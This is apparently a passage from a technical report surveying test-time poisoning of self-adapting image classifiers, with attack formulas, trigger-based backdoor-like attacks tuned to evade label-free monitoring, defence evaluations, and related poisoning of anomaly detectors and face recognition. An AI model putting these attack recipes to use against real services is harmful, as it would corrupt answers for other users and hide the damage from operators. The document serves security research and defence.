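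$$L_{dist} = \frac{1}{2|B_a|} \sum_{x \in B_a} \left[ \mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\theta_t) \,\|\, h(x;\hat\theta_t)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\hat\theta_t) \,\|\, h(x;\theta_t)\big) \right]$$

Here $h$ gives the class probabilities, $\theta_t$ is the service's current model and $\hat\theta_t$ is the surrogate. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The attacker optimizes the next set of pictures on the surrogate, so they submit each poisoned picture only once. This method requires a service that returns probabilities, because a label alone would give much less information for fitting the surrogate.

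The attacker also needs a substitute for the benign inputs they can't see. They could put some of their own clean pictures in the batch and attack those, but that again produces poison suited to a single batch. Su and colleagues found that the features of such poison were far from those of ordinary pictures.

They therefore have the attacker make the model wrong about the poisoned pictures themselves, while keeping the features of those pictures close to normal. If the model learns something false from a picture whose features look ordinary, it is more likely to apply the same lesson to other people's ordinary pictures. The attacker solves

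$$\min_{B_a} \max_{\lambda} \; \frac{1}{|B_a|} \sum_{x \in B_a} L_{atk}(x;\hat\theta_t) + \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \lambda_l \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu^l, \Sigma^l) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(\tilde\mu^l, \tilde\Sigma^l)\big)$$

where $\mu^l$ and $\Sigma^l$ are the mean and covariance of a clean picture's features just before normalization layer $l$, and $\tilde\mu^l$ and $\tilde\Sigma^l$ are those of its poisoned version. Each weight $\lambda_l$ starts at zero and rises for as long as the two differ, which makes the mismatch more and more costly. Su and colleagues call this feature consistency regularization.

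$L_{atk}$ has two versions. The high-entropy version makes the model unsure, but only among wrong answers. With ten classes, the attacker aims for a probability of 0 for the correct class and 1/9 for each of the others. This fixes the weakness in Cong and colleagues' poison, which did not ensure that the leading class was wrong.

A method that discards uncertain inputs can discard poison that makes the model uncertain, so the low-entropy version makes the model confidently assign each poisoned picture to a wrong class. A method that favours varied predictions would give these pictures less weight if they all led to the same class, so the attacker pairs each class with a different wrong one, preferring mistakes the model already tends to make.

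Su and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately on CIFAR-10-C. Averaged over TENT and two newer methods (EATA and SAR), the low-entropy attack produced a 20.0% error rate on benign inputs without feature consistency and 42.0% with it. The error rate was 27.7% when the attacker relied on the starting model and never updated the surrogate. It was 45.5% when the attacker had the service's actual parameters, not much higher than with the updated surrogate. For the high-entropy attack, the surrogate worked as well as the actual parameters.

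These results weaken one of Su and colleagues' own objections. They are probably right that outsiders rarely know the model's current parameters, but an attacker who can see the returned probabilities loses little by not knowing them.

### Which methods survive?

Su and colleagues ran their main experiments at the highest level of corruption, with a model that kept adapting as the type of corruption changed. Their "attack success rate" is the share of benign inputs that the model gets wrong, so it is 19.7% for TENT even without an attack. The table gives these figures as error on benign inputs, for CIFAR-10-C with the poison spread evenly through the stream. For comparison, the frozen model's error was 43.8%.

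| Adaptation method | No attack | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 72.4% | 52.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 18.7% | 34.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 24.6% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.0% | 19.1% |

TENT and RPL, which learn from every input without checking whether it is reliable, became much worse than a frozen model, which does not adapt. EATA, which ignores uncertain inputs, withstood the high-entropy attack better than the low-entropy one. CoTTA, which learns from a slowly changing average of its own past versions, and ROID, which keeps blending the adapted model with the original, each lost at most three points. When the attacker concentrated the same amount of poison in a short period, CoTTA's error under the high-entropy attack rose to 20.9%, still less than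 half the frozen model's.

On ImageNet-C, four adapting methods made fewer errors under attack than a frozen model, which can't be attacked in this way. Su and colleagues tested TENT, SAR, CoTTA and ROID, and the highest error rate under any attack was TENT's, at 78.0%. The frozen model got 82.1% of the pictures wrong.

The results on CIFAR-100-C were worse. SAR's error rose from 31.6% to 56.1%, against 46.2% for the frozen model. TENT's rose from 60.3% to 92.1%, but even without an attack TENT did worse than the frozen model. One older kind of poison, designed for ordinary training sets, reduced TENT's error to 33.9%, which suggests that TENT is too unstable here to be a good baseline for measuring an attack.

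The frozen model also does unusually badly in these tests because the corruption is so severe. On cleaner inputs, adapting improves accuracy less, but an attack can do as much damage. The frozen ResNet-50 in the DUA experiment would have kept its 76.2% accuracy on uncorrupted photographs. An average error rate also doesn't measure whether targeted attacks succeed. Adapting can make a model more accurate overall and still let an attacker choose the answer that one person gets.

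Su and colleagues tested older attacks under the same rules and found them much weaker. A version of Wu and colleagues' attack, modified to use the attacker's own pictures instead of other people's, raised TENT's error only from 19.7% to 26.0% and CoTTA's from 16.5% to 17.7%. Adding both an updated surrogate and feature consistency brought TENT's error to only 27.0%, so the lack of an updated surrogate was not the main reason the older attack was weaker.

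Inputs made for evasion were not much better as poison. AutoAttack's adversarial examples raised TENT's error to 26.3%. Ordinary PGD examples left it at 18.6%, slightly lower than with no attack, so an input that fools the model does not necessarily harm it when the model adapts to that input.

Su and colleagues conclude from these results that TTA methods are more robust than people had believed. The results support this well for lasting damage to the better methods, and the evidence is stronger because the attacker had generous advantages in other ways. The attacker supplied half of the inputs and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, nearly ten times the 8/255 limit common in work on evasion.

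The experiments by Su and colleagues are much weaker evidence about people who share a batch with the attacker. They report placing the poison between benign batches. If so, the poison mostly has to act through the updated parameters, while the attack by Wu and colleagues acts through the statistics of a shared batch. The experiments therefore differ from that attack in two ways, because the attacker can't see the other inputs and the poison is in a separate batch from them.

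### Misclassifying only the marked inputs

A May 2026 study by Nguyen and Nguyen comes closer to separating them. It puts the attacker's and the victim's inputs in the same batch but does not let the attacker read anyone else's. The attacker has the starting parameters but does not know the current ones or which adaptation method the service uses.

Such an attacker can't target a particular picture, so they choose a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern. They want the model to give their chosen label to any picture with the trigger and behave normally on the rest. The trigger might be a sticker on an object that the victim photographs, or a mark in material that the attacker supplies to an application the victim uses. The victim's picture is not strictly a benign input, because the attacker has changed something in it. But the trigger had little effect by itself. Without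 poison in the batch, the model gave pictures with the trigger the attacker's label less than 4% of the time.

This resembles a backdoor, except that the attacker never touches the training data. The poison works through the shared batch normalization statistics, as it does for Wu and colleagues. The attacker prepares it by rehearsing with their own pictures. In each rehearsal, they split the pictures at random into stand-ins for the victims $V$, poison $S$ and stand-ins for everyone else $B$. They add the trigger to the first group and the current perturbations to the second, which gives $\hat V$ and $\hat S$. They then run the whole batch through the starting model and compute two losses:

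$$L_{cls} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f([\hat V, \hat S, B])|_{\hat V}, \; y'\big), \qquad L_{stl} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p([V, S, B])|_B \,\|\, p([\hat V, \hat S, B])|_B\big)$$

$L_{cls}$ is the cross-entropy loss for the chosen label $y'$ on the stand-in victims, and is low when the attack works. $L_{stl}$ compares the predictions on everyone else's stand-ins with and without the attack, and is low when those predictions barely change. Repeating this with many random splits produces perturbations that do not depend on exactly which other pictures are in the batch.

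The two aims almost always conflict. Nguyen and Nguyen found that the gradients of the two losses pointed in opposing directions in 99.9% of steps. Adding the losses together cut the success rate on CIFAR-10-C from 87.4%, for an attacker who ignored stealth, to 37.7%. They therefore keep each step close to the gradient of the attack loss. If $a$ is that gradient and $c$ is the gradient of the stealth loss, the attacker picks the direction $d$ that solves

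$$\max_d \; \min_{w \in [0,1]} \; \big(wa + (1-w)c\big)^\top d \quad \text{with} \quad \|d-a\|_M \le \rho$$

The inner minimum makes the attacker consider the least favourable mix of the two aims, and the constraint keeps $d$ within an ellipsoid around $a$. The ellipsoid is narrower along the line from the attack gradient's direction towards the stealth gradient's. The matrix $M = I + \lambda uu^\top$ sets its shape, where $u$ is a unit vector along that line and $\lambda$ grows as the two gradients disagree more. The attacker can move at most $\rho/\sqrt{1+\lambda}$ along $u$, which is half as far at $\lambda = 3$ as at $\lambda = 0$. The success rate with this rule was 91.0%.

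The full tests covered five adaptation methods, two triggers and three image collections. The attack changed each pixel of the poisoned pictures by at most 16/255, and about 5% of the inputs carried the trigger. Success rates ranged from 67% to 97% and averaged about 88%. On ImageNet-C, the wave pattern succeeded at least 95% of the time against every method, including EATA and SAR, two newer methods that Su and colleagues had found harder to damage than TENT. An attacker who can share a batch with the victim and get a trigger into the victim's picture therefore doesn't need the model's current parameters or other people's inputs.

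Nguyen and Nguyen compared their attack with the one by Su and colleagues and with a grey-box attack that Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues described in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). Rifat and colleagues' attacker also has no access to other users' data, and can target either the model's answers as a whole or a particular class. Neither of these two attacks takes a trigger into account, so in their original form neither redirected more than 9% of the pictures with the trigger. After Nguyen and Nguyen adapted both to the task, the attack by Rifat and colleagues succeeded 50–63% of the time on CIFAR-10-C and 72–96% on ImageNet-C.

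### How stealthy is the attack?

An operator who has no labels can't measure accuracy, but can watch for odd patterns in the model's predictions. For instance, if an attack makes the model classify every stop sign as a speed limit sign, the model will predict speed limit signs suspiciously often. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore define stealth as keeping the predictions on untargeted inputs statistically similar to those of a model that adapts without an attack.

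They use two main measures. Entropy distribution drift measures how far the model's levels of uncertainty have shifted. Augmentation disagreement inconsistency measures changes in how consistent its answers are across cropped, flipped or otherwise altered versions of a picture. On CIFAR-10-C, their attack scored 0.23 and 21.1 respectively, against 0.60 and 28.1 for the adapted attack by Rifat and colleagues. The adapted attack by Su and colleagues was stealthier, at 0.16 and 18.1, but succeeded far less often.

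On these two measures, the elaborate rule for combining gradients made little difference. In the test with the wave pattern on CIFAR-10-C, the attack using the rule scored 0.225 and 20.2, while an attack that ignored stealth scored 0.245 and 20.1. The stronger evidence for the rule is how often the model predicts each class. Nguyen and Nguyen report that their attack kept these frequencies closer to normal, with a KL divergence of 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for the attack by Rifat and colleagues.

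None of these measures shows whether individual answers are right. If a model starts to call ten cats dogs and ten dogs cats, it still predicts the same number of each. Low scores mean that an operator without labels may not notice the attack, but other users could still be harmed.

Nguyen and Nguyen also present earlier attacks as able to affect only whole classes or the model in general. This understates the stealthy attack by Wu and colleagues, which changed the model's answer for one chosen picture and almost no others. The advance in 2026 was achieving similar selectivity without seeing the picture beforehand.

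### The threat models side by side

The table compares what each attacker knows and controls. Su and colleagues classify Cong and colleagues' attacker as grey-box, but that attacker knows neither the architecture nor the parameters, so black-box is closer to how this report uses the terms.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Reads others' inputs? | Aim | Attacker's share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
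| Wu and colleagues | White-box | Yes | Targeted or indiscriminate | 0.5–64% of a batch |
| Cong and colleagues | Black-box, but knows the adaptation method | No | Indiscriminate | 10–100% of the stream |
| Su and colleagues | Grey-box, and sees the probabilities for own inputs | No | Indiscriminate | 50% of the stream |
| Rifat and colleagues | Grey-box | No | Indiscriminate, or targeted at a class | — |
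| Nguyen and Nguyen | Grey-box | No | Targeted at inputs with a trigger | Varied |

Ranking the attacks by their headline percentages would be a mistake, because a 74% error rate on all benign inputs is a very different result from a 74% success rate on chosen inputs. The corruption levels also differ. Wu and colleagues used level 3, Su and colleagues used level 5, and Cong and colleagues used both uncorrupted pictures and level 5. Nguyen and Nguyen used all five levels for the CIFAR collections but only level 3 for ImageNet-C.

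All of these results come from research models and public image collections, and Nguyen and Nguyen state that they did not target any deployed system. In the experiments, the researchers decided which inputs went into each batch. An attacker would have to find a real service that adapts to its users' inputs. To exploit the batch statistics, they would also have to get enough malicious inputs into the same batch as the victim's. That could be easy on a small service with predictable batches and very hard on a busy one that mixes requests from thousands of people.

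## Which defences work against test-time poisoning?

Several defences make test-time poisoning much harder, but most published tests used attacks that were not designed to get around the defence. Adapting the model separately for each user completely protects users from one another, though it can lose much of the accuracy gained from adaptation.

An attacker can act through the batch normalization statistics or the updated parameters, and a defence that protects one may not protect the other.

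### Defences borrowed from evasion and data poisoning

Cleaning the training set does not help, because the attacker never touches it. An operator could instead refuse to adapt to inputs that look abnormal. But Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker can make the changes to the inputs almost invisible or disguise them as snow or fog, though the attacker then needs more malicious inputs.

Training on more varied pictures also makes little difference. AugMix and DeepAugment alter training pictures so that a network copes better with corruption. Wu and colleagues attacked networks trained with each method, using 10 malicious inputs in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C. Against test-time batch normalization, the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time with AugMix and 96.0% with DeepAugment, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

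Adversarial training, the main defence against evasion, helps more. Wu and colleagues reasoned that adversarial examples shift the batch normalization statistics during training, so a network trained on them should tolerate similar shifts in deployment. They tested two of the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks from RobustBench. With 8 malicious inputs in a batch of 200, the attack's success rate was about 80% lower than against an ordinary network.

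However, the attack still succeeded against these robust networks more than 70% of the time when it used 32 malicious inputs. Against an ordinary network, five inputs were enough to succeed 81% of the time, so adversarial training raised the number of inputs required roughly sixfold. The robust networks also became more accurate on corrupted pictures when they recomputed their statistics, so a developer can combine adversarial training with this recomputation.

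Wu and colleagues ran most of their defence tests on test-time batch normalization alone. Their usual attack does not account for the parameter updates that TENT and the pseudo-label methods make, so if it failed against a defended version of one of those methods, that omission, rather than the defence, might be the reason.

Cong and colleagues tested adversarial training and three ways of processing inputs before the model adapts to them. They sent 100 poisoned images to a network that used TTT and measured its accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 images. They processed the benign test images in the same way, because an operator cannot tell which images are poisoned.

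- Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value in 4 or 2 bits instead of 8, which leaves 16 or 4 levels instead of 256. The network's accuracy still fell as more poisoned pictures arrived.
- Random resizing and padding enlarges each picture by a random amount and adds a border of random width. This did not reduce the damage.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail. The poison still worked at quality settings of 90, 50 and 10 out of 100, and accuracy was lower with stronger compression.

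One likely reason for these failures is the size of the changes. The attacker could change each pixel's values by up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is about two steps when each colour has only 16 levels.

Adversarial training stopped the poisoning in Cong and colleagues' experiment, although their introduction says that none of the four defences is effective. They reject it because it lowered the network's accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long. The protection also may not hold against other attacks, because they trained the network on examples from the same generator that produced the poison. Networks trained on FGSM examples looked robust too, until Mądry and colleagues attacked them with PGD.

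These results do not conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, whose attack acts through batch statistics. The TTT networks use group normalization, which computes its statistics within each input, so the poison could only act through the parameters. Replacing the batch normalization layers therefore prevents attacks through batch statistics but not attacks through the parameters.

### Limiting the attacker's effect on the statistics

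A frozen model uses statistics from the training data, which a test input cannot change. Wu and colleagues mix these with the statistics of the current batch:

$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_s + (1-\tau)\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \tau\sigma_s^2 + (1-\tau)\sigma_t^2$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ come from the training data, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ from the batch. When $\tau$ is 0, the model uses only the batch, and when it is 1, only the training data. (The text of the preprint describes the two ends the other way round. The formula fits the results better, since both the attack's success and the model's accuracy fell as $\tau$ rose.)

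In the earlier example, four benign inputs had activations of −1, −1, 1 and 1, and an attacker's input with an activation of 9 raised the batch mean to 1.8, while the training mean was 0. With $\tau = 0.6$, the mixed mean is $0.4 \times 1.8 = 0.72$, so the benign 1s remain above the mean and keep their correct class. The attacker can respond with a larger activation. The mixed mean is 0.08 times the attacker's activation, so that activation must exceed 12.5 to push the mean past 1, compared with 5 without the defence.

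The standard deviation also remains too high, at about 2.47 after mixing, so the benign 1s have a normalized value of only 0.11. A model that required a value above 0.5 for class A would still misclassify them.

Mixing also weakens the useful part of adaptation by the same proportion, because the formula shrinks any shift in the batch mean, whether fog or an attacker causes it. Suppose there is no attacker, but fog adds 3 to every benign activation, giving 2, 2, 4 and 4. The batch mean is 3 and the mixed mean is 1.2. All four inputs are above the mixed mean, so the model puts them all in class A, as a frozen model would. With this mixture, the toy model can handle fog that adds up to about 1.67, compared with 1 for the frozen model and any amount for the fully adapting one.

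Real networks lost less accuracy. On ImageNet-C, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on corrupted pictures began to fall only when $\tau$ exceeded 0.6. With $\tau$ at 0.6, an attacker with 20 malicious inputs succeeded about 20% of the time against an adversarially trained network. Those pictures had a medium level of corruption, though, and the training statistics would probably be less suitable for more heavily corrupted ones.

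Wu and colleagues also noticed that their attack shifted the statistics most in the later layers, so they used only training statistics in the last few batch normalization layers. Doing this in the last eight layers lowered the attack's success rate against an ordinary network by about 40%. Even doing it in the last 16 lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures by only about 2%.

Combining the two measures lowered the attack's success rate by about 50% for an ordinary network and about 40% for an adversarially trained one, with almost no loss of accuracy. About half of the attacks with 20 malicious inputs still worked against the ordinary network, compared with all of them when it was undefended. Wu and colleagues warn that an attacker with more inputs may still succeed with high probability.

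### Replacing the mean with the median

*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) also proposes making the statistics harder to manipulate, by using the median of the batch in place of its mean. If an attacker adds ten activations of 9 to 100 benign activations spread evenly from −1 to 1, the mean rises from 0 to 0.82, but the median rises only to 0.10. If the attacker uses activations of 9,000 instead, the mean rises above 800 and the median stays at 0.10.

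If the attacker supplies fewer than half of the activations, the median must stay within the range of the benign ones. But this limits only one statistic in one layer, and a shift within the benign range can still change the model's answer, especially in a small batch. In the five-input example, the median is 1, so the benign 1s get a normalized value of 0 and fall into class B. Small shifts can also accumulate over many layers, because a shift in one layer changes the benign activations that reach the next.

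Nguyen and Nguyen's trigger-based attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN, compared with an average of about 88% in their main tests without it. They argue that MedBN works mainly by hiding the gradient. A small change to one activation usually leaves the median unchanged, so an attacker who optimizes inputs directly on a MedBN network gets a gradient of zero for most of them.

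The attacker avoids this problem by preparing the poison on the public starting model, which uses ordinary batch normalization. The resulting shifts carry over to the medians enough to change the model's answers. Defensive distillation failed against evasion for a similar reason.

This is only one kind of attack, and it may be a difficult one for MedBN, because the median protects most against extreme activations. Nguyen and Nguyen changed each pixel by at most 16/255, which is less likely to produce extreme activations than the unrestricted changes that Wu and colleagues mostly used.

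### Limiting what the model learns from each input

Su and colleagues tested defences meant to prevent lasting damage to the model's parameters. They started with simple entropy minimization on CIFAR-10-C at the highest level of corruption and added one defence at a time. The table shows the error on benign inputs under the low-entropy attack, which makes the model's predictions on the poisoned pictures confident but wrong, and the high-entropy attack, which makes them uncertain.

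| Method | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Entropy minimization | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| … with an entropy threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| … and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| … and averaged updates | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| … and random restoration | 20.4% | 20.3% |

The entropy threshold lets the model learn from an input only if the entropy of its prediction is below 5% of the maximum, which for ten classes means about 98% confidence. The threshold halved the error under the high-entropy attack. It helped much less against the low-entropy attack, which Su and colleagues had designed to get past such thresholds, and the model still made more errors than a frozen one.

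Augmentation made the largest difference to the low-entropy attack. It trains the model to make matching predictions for a picture and altered versions of it. Su and colleagues suggest that the alterations push a poisoned picture away from the direction the attacker chose.

For averaged updates, the system keeps a second copy of the parameters, $\bar\theta$, which follows the adapting model slowly:

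$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.999\,\bar\theta + 0.001\,\theta$$

The predictions of this slower, averaged copy then guide the updates to the main model. If the main model's parameters suddenly changed and stayed at their new values, the copy would need about 700 updates to move halfway towards them, so a short burst of poison has little effect on the copy.

Random restoration resets each parameter to its original value with 1% probability at every update. On its own, it gave error rates of 29.7% and 50.7% under the two attacks. Adding it to the other three defences did not help.

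The defended model's 20% error is close to the 19.7% that TENT had without any attack, and less than half the frozen model's error. This is the strongest evidence that a developer can keep most of the benefit of adaptation while limiting lasting damage. It does not show which defences are necessary, because each test after the first included all the earlier defences. For example, augmentation might have worked just as well without the threshold.

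A service can also limit the outputs it returns to users. The surrogate model in Su and colleagues' attack learned from the probabilities that the service returned. If a service returned only labels, the attacker might have to rely on the public starting model. The strongest attack using the starting model caused less error than the strongest attack using an updated surrogate. Averaged over TENT, EATA and SAR, the error was 35.4% rather than 42.7% on CIFAR-10-C, and 54.9% rather than 62.0% on CIFAR-100-C.

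Withholding probabilities might therefore reduce the error by about seven percentage points, but honest users would no longer know how confident the model was. Withholding them would not affect the attacks by Cong and colleagues or Nguyen and Nguyen, since neither attack uses the service's outputs.

### Do these defences protect people in the same batch?

Su and colleagues placed the poison between benign batches, so their tests provide little evidence about an attacker who shares a batch with the victim. Nguyen and Nguyen tested similar defences in a shared batch and found them less effective.

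Entropy filters, which discard inputs with uncertain predictions, did not help against Nguyen and Nguyen's attack. With a faint wave pattern as the trigger on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time against EATA and 95.9% against SAR, which both use such a filter, and 89.6% against TENT, which does not. Nguyen and Nguyen found that the model's predictions were more certain on poisoned inputs than on benign ones, so the filter would keep the poisoned inputs.

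A filter that detected the poison would also act too late. The model computes the entropy from its predictions, which already depend on the batch statistics. By the time the filter excludes an input from the parameter update, that input has affected those statistics. To protect the other inputs in the batch, the operator would have to remove the suspicious ones and run the rest through the network again.

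CoTTA, which uses augmentation, averaged updates and random restoration, did better at first. It reduced the attack's success rate to 13.6% when the trigger was the wave pattern and 13.0% when it was a small patch. Nguyen and Nguyen then altered the poisoned pictures, for example by blurring, cropping and flipping them. This raised the success rate to about 41% for both triggers.

Nguyen and Nguyen attribute CoTTA's initial success to the averaged updates. They argue that the augmented poison produces more consistent updates, which build up in the average. This may be only part of the explanation, because their attack works through the statistics of the current batch, which a slow average of the parameters does not protect. CoTTA's augmentation may also have contributed, and the test does not separate its effect from that of averaging.

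The attacker recovered much of the lost success without optimizing the poison against CoTTA, and might recover more by doing so. The results of Su and colleagues have a similar limitation. Their best combination relies on augmentation and averaging, but they did not test it with poison prepared to survive either one.

Vassilev and colleagues advise testing each defence with attacks designed to beat it, and that applies here too. A mathematical guarantee would be better still. Randomized smoothing provides one for small changes to the input being classified, but a guarantee against test-time poisoning would need to limit what an attacker could do by changing a certain number of other inputs, whether in the same batch or earlier in the stream. Wu and colleagues, Su and colleagues, and Cong and colleagues support their defences with experiments but offer no such guarantee.

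### Adapting separately for each input or user

The simplest way to get such a guarantee is to stop different people's inputs from affecting the same model, for instance by resetting the model after every input. Wu and colleagues note that methods that adapt to one input at a time usually perform worse than those that use a batch.

In measurements by Cong and colleagues, most of TTT's improvement in accuracy came from what the network had learned from earlier pictures. Their ResNet-18 network classified 71.4% of foggy CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when frozen. Adapting to each picture and then resetting the network raised this only to 73.9%. When the network first adapted to 1,000 other foggy pictures and kept those changes, its accuracy was 81.9%. On low-contrast pictures, the three figures were 83.6%, 84.0% and 88.4%.

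A compromise is to keep a separate adapted state for each user. With a method like TENT, this would take little storage, because less than 1% of the parameters adapt. Someone who sends thousands of foggy pictures could get most of the benefit of adaptation, and an attacker with their own account could damage only their own results.

Someone who sends three pictures would gain much less, since three pictures give unreliable statistics. Mixing in the training statistics would help. Wu and colleagues note that researchers introduced this method to stabilize adaptation on small batches before anyone proposed it as a defence.

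Separate accounts protect a victim only if the attacker's inputs arrive through a different account. Nguyen and Nguyen point out that their attack does not require a different account. For example, a company might use one account to classify pictures that strangers upload to its website. An attacker could upload poisoned pictures, which would reach the same adapted model as everyone else's. To prevent this, the company would have to separate the pictures by uploader, but many uploaders might send only one.

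The accuracy an operator loses by not adapting at all depends on how far conditions differ from the training data. The table shows Cong and colleagues' results without an attacker, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The adapted model had used TENT on 8,000 benign pictures of the same kind as the test pictures.

| Test pictures | Frozen model's accuracy | Accuracy with TENT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.0% | 92.1% |
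| Severe glass blur | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| Severe fog | 64.8% | 85.4% |
| Severe contrast corruption | 19.2% | 84.3% |

On unaltered pictures, the frozen model is safer and slightly more accurate, so adapting adds risk for no gain. With severe contrast corruption, the frozen model is nearly useless, and an operator might reasonably accept some risk of poisoning. The choice is harder if one wrong answer could do serious harm, because an average gain in accuracy does not protect the person an attacker targets. An operator could turn adaptation on only when conditions change, but would need a detector that an attacker could not trigger by submitting a few strange pictures.

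## Where else can unlabelled inputs steer a model?

Unlabelled inputs can steer any system that learns from the data it receives if nobody checks the data first. Researchers attacked several such systems more than a decade before Wu and colleagues attacked test-time adaptation. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* said in 2012 that earlier research on poisoning had covered only simple anomaly detectors, which learn without labels. That overlooked the attacks on spam filters, but unlabelled data were among the first targets.

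One person's input can also change another person's answer in a model that learns nothing during deployment. This happens in some language models when the inputs in a batch compete for limited space.

### Network anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic differs from it. Normal traffic changes over time, so the operator keeps retraining the detector on recent traffic, which is too much to check by hand. An attacker can send traffic that looks harmless, wait for the detector to be retrained on it, and then launch an attack that the detector now classifies as normal.

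Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, worked out how much traffic this takes for one simple detector. It represents each request to a web server as a point, computes the mean $c$ of the points it has accepted, and accepts a new point $x$ if

$$\|x - c\| \le r$$

The attacker wants the detector to accept a point outside this radius. They can add points but cannot alter or delete existing ones, and they know the detector and its training data. In a longer account, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) argue that this knowledge is fairly easy to get, because an attacker who eavesdrops on the same traffic can collect roughly the same data the detector receives.

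The attacker's best strategy is to send a point at the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack. The detector accepts it and the centre moves slightly that way. The edge moves too, so the next point can lie a little farther out. Let $D_i$ be the distance the centre has moved after $i$ malicious points, measured in units of $r$. If the detector started with $n$ points and remembers everything,

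$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Each new point counts for less as the memory grows, so the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph had reached this reassuring result in 2006. But a detector that never forgets is also slow to adjust to genuine changes. If it instead gives every new point a fixed weight of $1/n$, the centre moves by the same amount each time, and

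$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

Suppose $n$ is 1,000 and the planned attack lies five radii from the centre, so the centre has to move four radii. The attacker needs about 53,600 points against the detector that keeps every point, and 4,000 against the one with fixed weights. Kloft and Laskov also simulated a detector that replaces the stored point nearest to the new one. Its centre moved steadily, and with high-dimensional data almost as fast as with fixed weights.

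These figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. If they send only a share $\nu$ of it, the expected movement of the fixed-weight detector's centre at each step is

$$\frac{1}{n}\big(\nu - (1-\nu)D\big)$$

Each malicious point pushes the centre outwards by the same amount, while normal points pull it back harder the farther it has moved. The two effects balance when the centre has moved $D = \nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, where $\nu$ is the attacker's share of the traffic. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by only about 0.05 radii, however long they keep going. Moving it by one radius would take half the traffic, and moving it by four would take 80%.

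The calculation assumes that the detector accepts all normal traffic. Once the centre has moved far enough, the detector may start to reject some normal traffic, and rejected points no longer pull the centre back. The longer paper removes this assumption and instead limits how many false alarms the attack may cause. In practice, the operator would have to watch the false alarm rate and stop the detector from learning when the rate rises.

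Kloft and Laskov checked their results with 2,950 normal requests to a research institute's web server and 69 attacks from a penetration-testing tool, and report that the theoretical bounds were tight. After the attacker stops, normal points gradually undo the shift, provided the detector still accepts them. With fixed weights and $n = 1{,}000$, about 690 normal points undo half of it.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied how to poison and defend a more complicated detector. It uses principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation in past traffic, and flags traffic that does not fit them. An attacker who plans to flood one route can first send irregular bursts of extra traffic along it. If the bursts add enough variation, the main patterns will include that route, and the detector may miss the flood. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues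 (2019) class this as a causative attack on integrity, in the terms of Barreno and colleagues. Its effect lasts until the operator retrains the detector on traffic without the bursts.

### Face recognition that updates itself

The same strategy of moving a boundary step by step works on some face recognition systems. When a device's owner sets up such a system, a neural network turns a few pictures of the owner into features, which the device stores as a template. It later accepts any face whose features are close enough to the template. Because people age, grow beards and change their glasses, many systems add newly accepted pictures to the template, in effect labelling each one "owner" themselves.

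*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) showed how an attacker could use these updates to gain lasting access. The attacker has one photograph of the owner, can stand in front of the device's camera and, in the main version, knows the neural network. They use the network's gradient to design coloured glasses that shift the features of their own face towards the owner's. When the device accepts the attacker, it adds the picture to the owner's template. The attacker then switches to glasses that disguise them a little less, and repeats this until the device accepts their face without glasses.

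How quickly this works depends on how the system compares a new picture with the template. For example, features might lie on a line, with ten pictures of the owner at 0, the attacker at 1.5 and an acceptance distance of 1. A system that measures the distance to the nearest stored picture will accept the attacker after a single malicious picture at 1, because the attacker is then 0.5 away from a stored picture. A system that measures the distance to the average will accept the attacker only once the average reaches 0.5. The first malicious picture moves the average to 0.09, and it takes seven to move it past 0.5.

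Lovisotto and colleagues tested 1,000 attacker-victim pairs on three face recognition networks. They counted an attack as successful if the system accepted more than half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The ranges below cover the three networks, for systems that weight old and new pictures equally.

| How the system compares faces | After 1 malicious picture | After 3 | After 10 |
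|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the average | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Distance to the nearest picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Boundary learned by a support vector machine | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The owner probably wouldn't notice the attack, because the system rejected them barely more often than before. In an earlier attack by Biggio and others, the system rejected the owner more than 90% of the time after ten malicious pictures. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the size of the original template and partly to the update rule. The earlier system discarded old pictures as it added new ones, so malicious pictures gradually replaced the owner's.

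An attacker who did not know the network did much worse. With glasses designed on a surrogate, success rates after ten pictures ranged from 5% to 30%. Most failures occurred because the system never accepted the disguise. Even this attacker had some help from the target system, which they had used to learn how strong a disguise it would accept. All the tests used existing photographs with the glasses added digitally. Printed glasses in front of a real camera would give the attacker less precise control.

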